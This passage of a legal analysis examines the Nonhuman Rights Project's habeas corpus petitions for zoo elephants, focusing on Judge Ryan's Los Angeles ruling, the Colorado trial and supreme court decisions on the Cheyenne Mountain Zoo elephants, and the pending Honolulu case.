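The elephants' move to Oklahoma gave the court a new reason to doubt its jurisdiction. The NhRP argued that the petition should count as filed on May 16, when the elephants were still in Los Angeles. It also argued that the Los Angeles Zoo kept constructive custody of them after the move, because the zoo still owned Billy and seemed to have a property interest in Tina, whom the San Diego Zoo owned.

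In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Memorandum of Decision* (2025), issued on June 12, Judge William Ryan accepted that he had jurisdiction and assumed, without deciding, that the NhRP had standing. He did not explain why he still had jurisdiction after the move. He also did not discuss Harrell's requirement, which might not have been an obstacle here because a city is a public body. His ruling therefore does not resolve the dispute over private detention.

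Ryan then turned to the first words of section 1473, which offers the writ to "a person." He looked up the word's ordinary meaning in three Merriam-Webster dictionaries, found that a person is a human being, and concluded that the statute "applies to humans only." The NhRP lost, and Ryan's reading exposed a weakness in its position. In the Fresno case, it had asked judges to give the words "any pretense," which appear in the same sentence as "person," their ordinary meaning.

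The NhRP had anticipated the problem in Fresno, arguing that section 1473 only sets out a procedure and does not define "person," so judges must look to the common law to decide who has the right to liberty. It cited *In re Hall* (1882), in which Connecticut's highest court let a woman become a lawyer under a statute that admitted "persons," regardless of what the legislators had expected. *Hall* is not much help, because women were already persons in ordinary English and elephants are not. A better objection to Ryan is that general dictionaries are a poor guide to a legal term that also covers corporations, and he did not explain why the ordinary sense should control here, although DiFiore's point about corporations and custody would have given him a reason.

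The NhRP had also described how judges had extended the writ since *Somerset*. Ryan replied that "there must be outer bounds of that expansion" and that he knew of no time when a court had "appeared inclined" to extend it to nonhuman beings. The second claim is overstated, because two New York trial judges had issued orders to show cause for animals, and the NhRP had reported in Connecticut that a court in Argentina had granted an animal the writ. The majority opinion in Happy's case, which Ryan also cited, supported him better, although a New York ruling does not bind a California judge.

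Ryan did not doubt that Billy and Tina were "extraordinarily cognitively complex beings," but he thought that they "lack bodily liberty in the way it is contemplated on habeas corpus." He also used the NhRP's custody argument against it, reasoning that if the zoo had custody because it owned the elephants, they were property. But the NhRP could accept that the law treats elephants as property and still ask a judge to change the law. Mansfield freed Somerset even though Steuart claimed to own him.

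The NhRP had asked Ryan to assume for the moment that the elephants could have a right to liberty and to order the zoo to respond. He refused and denied the petition because it did not make a prima facie case. Whether an elephant can hold the right is a question of law, so Ryan could answer it immediately. He could also have issued the order and answered the question later, as the state supreme court has done in at least one human case, but California's rules did not clearly require him to wait.

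He added that animals have "protections, though not rights," and that the legislature should develop those protections as society's views change. The protections can be hard to use, as an earlier lawsuit shows. In 2012 a judge banned bullhooks and electric shocks at the Los Angeles Zoo and ordered it to loosen the soil in the elephant yards and let the elephants exercise for at least two hours a day. The state supreme court reversed that decision on procedural grounds in 2017.

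### Where the elephants are now

After Ryan's ruling, the NhRP said it was considering its next steps. It now lists the case as concluded, and its timeline records no appeal. In December 2025 Berry promised a new public campaign to free Billy and Tina. He also said the group had studied seventeen ways to improve animals' access to the courts.

Billy and Tina went to live with the Tulsa Zoo's five Asian elephants. News on 6's *Tulsa Zoo celebrates as Billy and Tina join the herd* reported in September 2025 that keepers had introduced Tina to three of the resident elephants, Sooky, Sneezy and Booper, and Billy to Sooky. On March 27, 2026, BriefGlance's *Hollywood's Roar* reported that Tina, then 59, had a life-threatening uterine infection. The actor Samuel L. Jackson was urging the zoo to send both elephants to a sanctuary.

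The Fresno zoo's breeding plan worked. Nolwazi and Amahle were both pregnant by Mabu when the NhRP went to the California Supreme Court, and each gave birth to a male calf in August 2024. According to ABC News' *A second elephant calf in 2 weeks is born*, these were the first elephants born at the zoo, and its chief executive called them "a historic milestone." Ybarra (2025), in *An exclusive look behind the scenes*, reported that the calves, Thando and Davu, were growing up in the zoo's barn in March 2025.

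## Colorado: the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo elephants and the 2025 ruling

Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo were five female African elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo in Colorado Springs. All five were born in the wild and were between 40 and 54 years old when the NhRP went to court for them in June 2023. Kimba and Lucky had lived at the zoo since 1981.

In its petition, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2023) asked a judge to release the elephants to an accredited sanctuary. As in Fresno, it argued that the elephants would be "persons" for purposes of habeas corpus once the judge recognized their right to bodily liberty.

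The zoo sits on a steep mountainside next to housing. According to the petition, the outdoor exhibit covered 0.83 acres, and the elephants could use a second yard of two acres only a few days a month. They spent at least half of each day in a noisy barn with a rubberized concrete floor. Bob Jacobs, one of the NhRP's experts, watched them for two hours and saw several rocking, swaying and bobbing their heads, which he took as signs of harm.

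The zoo described a very different life. The Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society's *Answer Brief* (2024) mentions three to five training sessions a day for each elephant, daily medical screenings and "elephant yoga." Its keepers knew that Kimba relied on Lucky when exploring new places and that Missy liked them to throw food into her mouth. The zoo did not dispute that elephants are autonomous.

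In August 2023 the zoo asked the court to dismiss the case. A judge considering such a request must assume the petitioner's factual claims are true, so the zoo could argue about the law but not present its own evidence.

### Bentley's three grounds

Judge Eric Bentley dismissed the petition on December 3, 2023, in an order that the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Notice of Appeal* (2024) reprints in full. He accepted that Colorado's habeas statute applies to private holders, the point on which the NhRP had lost in Fresno. But he ruled against the NhRP for three other reasons.

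One reason was that the elephants lacked standing. The statute offers the writ to "any person," which Bentley read as covering humans and the legal entities they create. He also found nothing in the common law that extended the writ to animals. The zoo had argued that elephants cannot have rights because they cannot bear duties, but Bentley declined to settle that dispute. He wrote that "the reality is simpler": humans made the legal system and gave rights to humans. He accepted that people might call this speciesist, and added that elephants would have done otherwise if they had founded the society. This candidly describes existing law but gives no reason to keep it, and the NhRP was asking him to change it.

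Bentley also held that the NhRP was not a proper next friend. Like Judge Bentivegna in Connecticut, he cited *Whitmore v. Arkansas* for the idea that a next friend needs a significant relationship with the detainee. He also cited *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), in which federal judges refused to let an animal rights group sue over the copyright in a monkey's selfies. The NhRP's contact with the five elephants consisted of Jacobs's two hours and one other short visit. Bentley wondered who got to be the "elephant Lorax," after the Dr. Seuss character who speaks for the trees, and thought the zoo had the better claim.

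The NhRP answered on appeal that the statute lets "some person on his behalf" sign a petition and requires no relationship between the two. This reading of the text seems right. Bentley's more interesting objection was that nobody had shown what these elephants would want. They were old, and the NhRP proposed to take them from familiar keepers to an unfamiliar place about 2,000 miles away. Even if any stranger may file a petition, a judge would need an answer to this objection before ordering the move.

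His last ground was that the zoo was not confining the elephants unlawfully. Taking the NhRP's evidence as true, he found that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary and that their confinement might be "substantially harmful." But the law allows zoos to exhibit elephants, and the NhRP did not allege that this zoo had broken any statute or industry standard. If there was a wrong, he wrote, it was one "for which the law does not currently provide a remedy."

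Bentley presented this ground as one that would hold even if the elephants had standing, but it partly depends on their having no common law right to liberty. If they had that right, violating it would be unlawful without any statute, and Bentley's main answer was again that they had no such right. Only his point that legislators have authorized zoos to keep animals is independent of that question. That authorization also makes *Somerset* an awkward precedent for the NhRP.

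Bentley refused to make the NhRP pay the zoo's legal fees because its petition was a "good faith attempt to establish a new theory of law." He also suggested legislation that would let private groups, or animals through representatives, sue to enforce welfare statutes. Bentley ruled only that he had no power to move the elephants, but the zoo's president announced the decision in *CMZoo Responds to Dismissal of Lawsuit* (Chastain, 2023) under a headline that the judge had ruled the elephants "Should Stay in Their Own Home."

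### The supreme court's opinion

Habeas appeals in Colorado go straight to the state supreme court. On January 21, 2025, the court upheld the dismissal 6-0 in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025). Justice Maria Berkenkotter wrote the opinion. The seventh justice, William Hood, did not take part and gave no reason, which is the court's usual practice (Colorado Politics, 2025).

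She started from the claim that in Colorado "the right to habeas corpus is defined by statute," so the case depended on what legislators meant by "any person." She consulted two dictionaries and a general definition that applies across Colorado's statutes, and concluded that legislators meant human beings. Including animals would be a "monumental change," which she expected legislators to make explicitly. Because elephants are not persons under the statute, they have no standing, and the trial court had no jurisdiction.

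Most of the remaining discussion supports this holding. Berkenkotter wrote that the common law would not help the NhRP even if it governed the case, because no American court had recognized the legal personhood of a nonhuman species. She also wrote that habeas corpus depends on personhood, not autonomy, that a transfer to a sanctuary is not liberty, and that the NhRP should take its case to the legislature.

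A later Colorado judge might treat the passage on the common law as a second, alternative holding. The remarks about sanctuaries and the legislature probably carry less weight. Berkenkotter also repeated the New York majority's worry about disrupting farming and medical research, but said that the legislature's intent mattered "far more." She described the Connecticut ruling that elephants cannot bear duties, but did not adopt that argument herself.

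Because the elephants lacked standing, the justices did not decide whether the petition made a prima facie case. They also did not rule on Bentley's next friend objection. Colorado's highest court has therefore not decided whether the zoo would be violating the elephants' right to liberty if they had one.

Berkenkotter incorrectly wrote that courts had denied every NhRP petition "for the same or very similar reasons." Judge Harrell had denied the Fresno petition because the state of California did not have custody of the elephants. Berkenkotter's opinion rejects that requirement for Colorado, accepting that the writ is available against "anyone, whether a state actor or not."

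### Does "person" mean a human being?

The general definition of "person" in Colorado's statutes covers "any individual, corporation, government," several kinds of business and any "other legal entity." Berkenkotter cited it to support reading "person" in the habeas statute as a human being, but the definition is clearly broader. Bentley's earlier reading was more careful because it included the entities that humans create.

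Her conclusion can still be defended. The habeas statute concerns someone who is "confined or restrained of his liberty," which excludes corporations, for the reason DiFiore gave in Happy's case, and leaves individuals. The conclusion then depends on the meaning of "individual," which the definition does not explain. In its *Opening Brief* (2024), the Nonhuman Rights Project pointed out that one meaning of "individual" is simply an organism, and that the zoo itself had called its elephants "individuals" and had mourned a tiger as a "beloved individual." This is not very persuasive, because in a list alongside corporations and governments the word most naturally refers to a human.

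The phrase "other legal entity" is a bigger problem for the court's reasoning. An elephant with a recognized right might count as a legal entity, so a judge cannot use the phrase to decide whether to recognize the right. The NhRP quoted the law professor Matthew Liebman, who wrote in *Animal Plaintiffs* (2024) that personhood is "a juridical category rather than a biological one." Berkenkotter cited *Black's Law Dictionary* for the definition of a person as "a human being." The NhRP replied that the dictionary's 2019 edition quotes the jurist John Salmond, who thought that any being capable of rights or duties is a person, "whether a human being or not."

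Even so, Berkenkotter was probably right about what the legislators meant. The NhRP's own brief traces the provision to 1868 and describes it as essentially unchanged, and it is hard to believe that anyone in Colorado then meant to let elephants seek habeas corpus. Judge Ryan read California's statute the same way five months after Berkenkotter's ruling. The NhRP has a better chance with its main argument, that the legislators' meaning does not decide the matter.

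### Who decides how far the writ reaches?

Colorado's constitution, like California's, restricts the suspension of habeas corpus. The NhRP argued that this clause protects the writ as it exists at common law, so legislators may change the procedure for seeking it but may not narrow the group that can use it. On this reading, judges would decide whom the word "person" in the statute covers. Even the New York majority that ruled against Happy had accepted that courts ultimately define the scope of the common law writ.

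Both sides relied on *Jones v. Williams* (2019), in which the state supreme court wrote that a judge's power to hear habeas petitions comes from "constitutional and statutory grants of authority." Berkenkotter quoted that line, but a few paragraphs later she omitted the constitution, writing that, "as noted," statute defines the right.

The other precedents she cited do not fill the gap, leaving this the weakest step in the opinion. In *Ryan v. Cronin* (1976), the court had written that the habeas statute and the court's own rules "delineate" the right. The zoo read "delineate" as "set the limits of", while the NhRP read it as "describe". *White v. Rickets* (1984) concerned a convicted prisoner. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Reply Brief* (2024) correctly argued that the provision discussed there covers when prisoners may go free, not who may ask for the writ.

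The zoo had argued, more persuasively, that applying the statutory definition does not suspend habeas corpus, because the writ never protected animals. But a judge can know that only by asking what the common law writ covered, and Berkenkotter said she did not need to do so. Her alternative passage on the common law therefore matters more than she suggested, because it can support the result even if the statutory argument fails.

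That passage relies mainly on the lack of any American precedent, which is a weak reason on its own. The NhRP cited foreign rulings, including the Argentine one it had used in Connecticut and one for an elephant in Pakistan. Colorado's justices also change the common law without waiting for legislators, as they did in *Rudnicki v. Bianco* (2021) when they abandoned a rule that only parents could recover the cost of an injured child's medical care. Still, giving an animal a right to liberty is a much bigger step than changing who can recover medical bills, and a court can reasonably demand stronger arguments for it.

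### Autonomy and the sanctuary

Berkenkotter objected that habeas corpus does not depend on passing "some type of autonomous capacity test." The zoo had gone further and warned that such a test would threaten vulnerable humans. Neither objection applies to the NhRP's position, because the NhRP claims that autonomy is enough for a right to liberty, not that it is necessary. An infant could have the right for some other reason.

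The zoo tried more directly to explain why species matters. It argued that past exclusions based on race and sex were social constructions, whereas the line between humans and elephants is biological. The biological difference is real, but that does not show that it should decide who may be kept in captivity. The NhRP's reliance on autonomy had the same gap in Colorado as in New York.

Bentley had left open whether a move to a sanctuary counts as release, but Berkenkotter addressed the question. At oral argument, the NhRP had conceded that it did not want the zoo to open its gates and let the elephants roam Colorado Springs. Berkenkotter concluded that the NhRP was "not actually seeking the right to liberty" but only a different confinement, and gave this as another reason to deny relief. She cited *White*, where the prisoner's petition failed because he asked only to be confined somewhere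 else.

The NhRP replied that she had confused a right with the remedy for violating it. The prisoner in *White* had not claimed that his confinement violated his rights, but the NhRP made that claim for the elephants. In *Horton v. Suthers* (2002), the same court had held that a habeas petitioner may ask for less than complete release. Colorado also allows the writ in child custody disputes, as Bentley noted.

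The NhRP is right about the law of remedies. When full freedom is impossible, a sanctuary that gives an elephant far more choice about where to walk and whom to be with could be a sensible remedy. But the objection still has some force against the claimed right to liberty. A sanctuary is also involuntary captivity, so it violates an elephant's liberty if all such captivity does. If only bad captivity violates it, the claim starts to look like one about welfare.

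### Rehearing and reactions

On February 4, 2025, the NhRP asked the justices to reconsider. Its *Petition for Rehearing Pursuant to C.A.R. 40* (2025) repeated the objections about the common law and the sanctuary, and argued that jurisdiction should not have depended on personhood. It quoted the historian Paul Halliday, who found that in old English habeas cases "what modern law would call 'standing' was simply not an issue."

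It also objected to Berkenkotter's use of *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), in which a federal appeals court held that whales and dolphins could not sue under several environmental statutes. The passage she quoted concerned whether a statute authorizes someone to sue, which the federal judges did not treat as a question of jurisdiction. The criticism is fair, though it might not have changed the outcome. Bentley had already observed that the main question was the same whether a judge called it standing or merits.

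The NhRP's broadest complaint was that the ruling endangered people, because legislators can cut back habeas corpus if it is only "a mere statutory remedy." Its director, Christopher Berry, said in a press release that "anyone who cares about civil liberties should be concerned" (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025). The complaint has some merit, because Berkenkotter made no exception for humans when she wrote that statute defines the right. But she also acknowledged that the constitution grants the right to seek the writ, and a judge could use that against a law that barred some people from seeking it. The justices denied the request on February 10 and left the January opinion unchanged (Colorado Supreme Court, 2025).

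The law firm Duane Morris called the ruling unsurprising in *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren’t Persons* (2025). But a critic quoted in Colorado Politics thought the justices had missed a chance to bring the law into line with "current cultural and scientific understandings about animals."

The Cheyenne Mountain Zoo (2025) welcomed the ruling and called the lawsuit "frivolous," although Bentley had found that the NhRP brought it in good faith. The zoo also accused the NhRP of using the courts to raise money. According to the Associated Press (2025), the zoo argued that moving the elephants at their age would be cruel, and that they had neither the skills nor the desire to join a larger herd. This is a serious argument against the move, but no judge weighed it against the NhRP's evidence.

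### Kimba's death

Kimba died in 2026 without having had a hearing on her confinement. *The NhRP's Statement on the Passing of Kimba the Elephant* (Holt, 2026), published on October 13, describes her as born in the wild in South Africa and captive for more than four decades, but does not give a cause of death. The ruling had also left Missy, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo at the zoo, and the statement contains no news of them.

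### The Honolulu Zoo case

The question is still open in Hawai‘i, where the NhRP has gone to court for Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. A trial court rejected the NhRP's case on January 16, 2024, as the Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society pointed out to Colorado's justices. An appeals court ruled on January 28, 2026, and Hawai‘i's supreme court then agreed to hear the case. The supreme court held oral argument on November 9, a few weeks after Fahey filed his brief supporting the elephants.

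The Colorado decision offers the Hawai‘i justices limited guidance because it interprets a Colorado statute. They have to work out for themselves what Hawai‘i law means and whether legislators or judges decide who can use the writ. They could more easily adopt Berkenkotter's argument that no American court has ever ruled for an animal.

If a court ruled for Mari and Vaigai, zoos in other states could no longer make that argument. Even an order for a hearing on the merits would be a significant change, because the Honolulu Zoo would have to answer the NhRP's evidence about what captivity does to elephants. No judge in Connecticut, California or Colorado ever required a zoo to do that.
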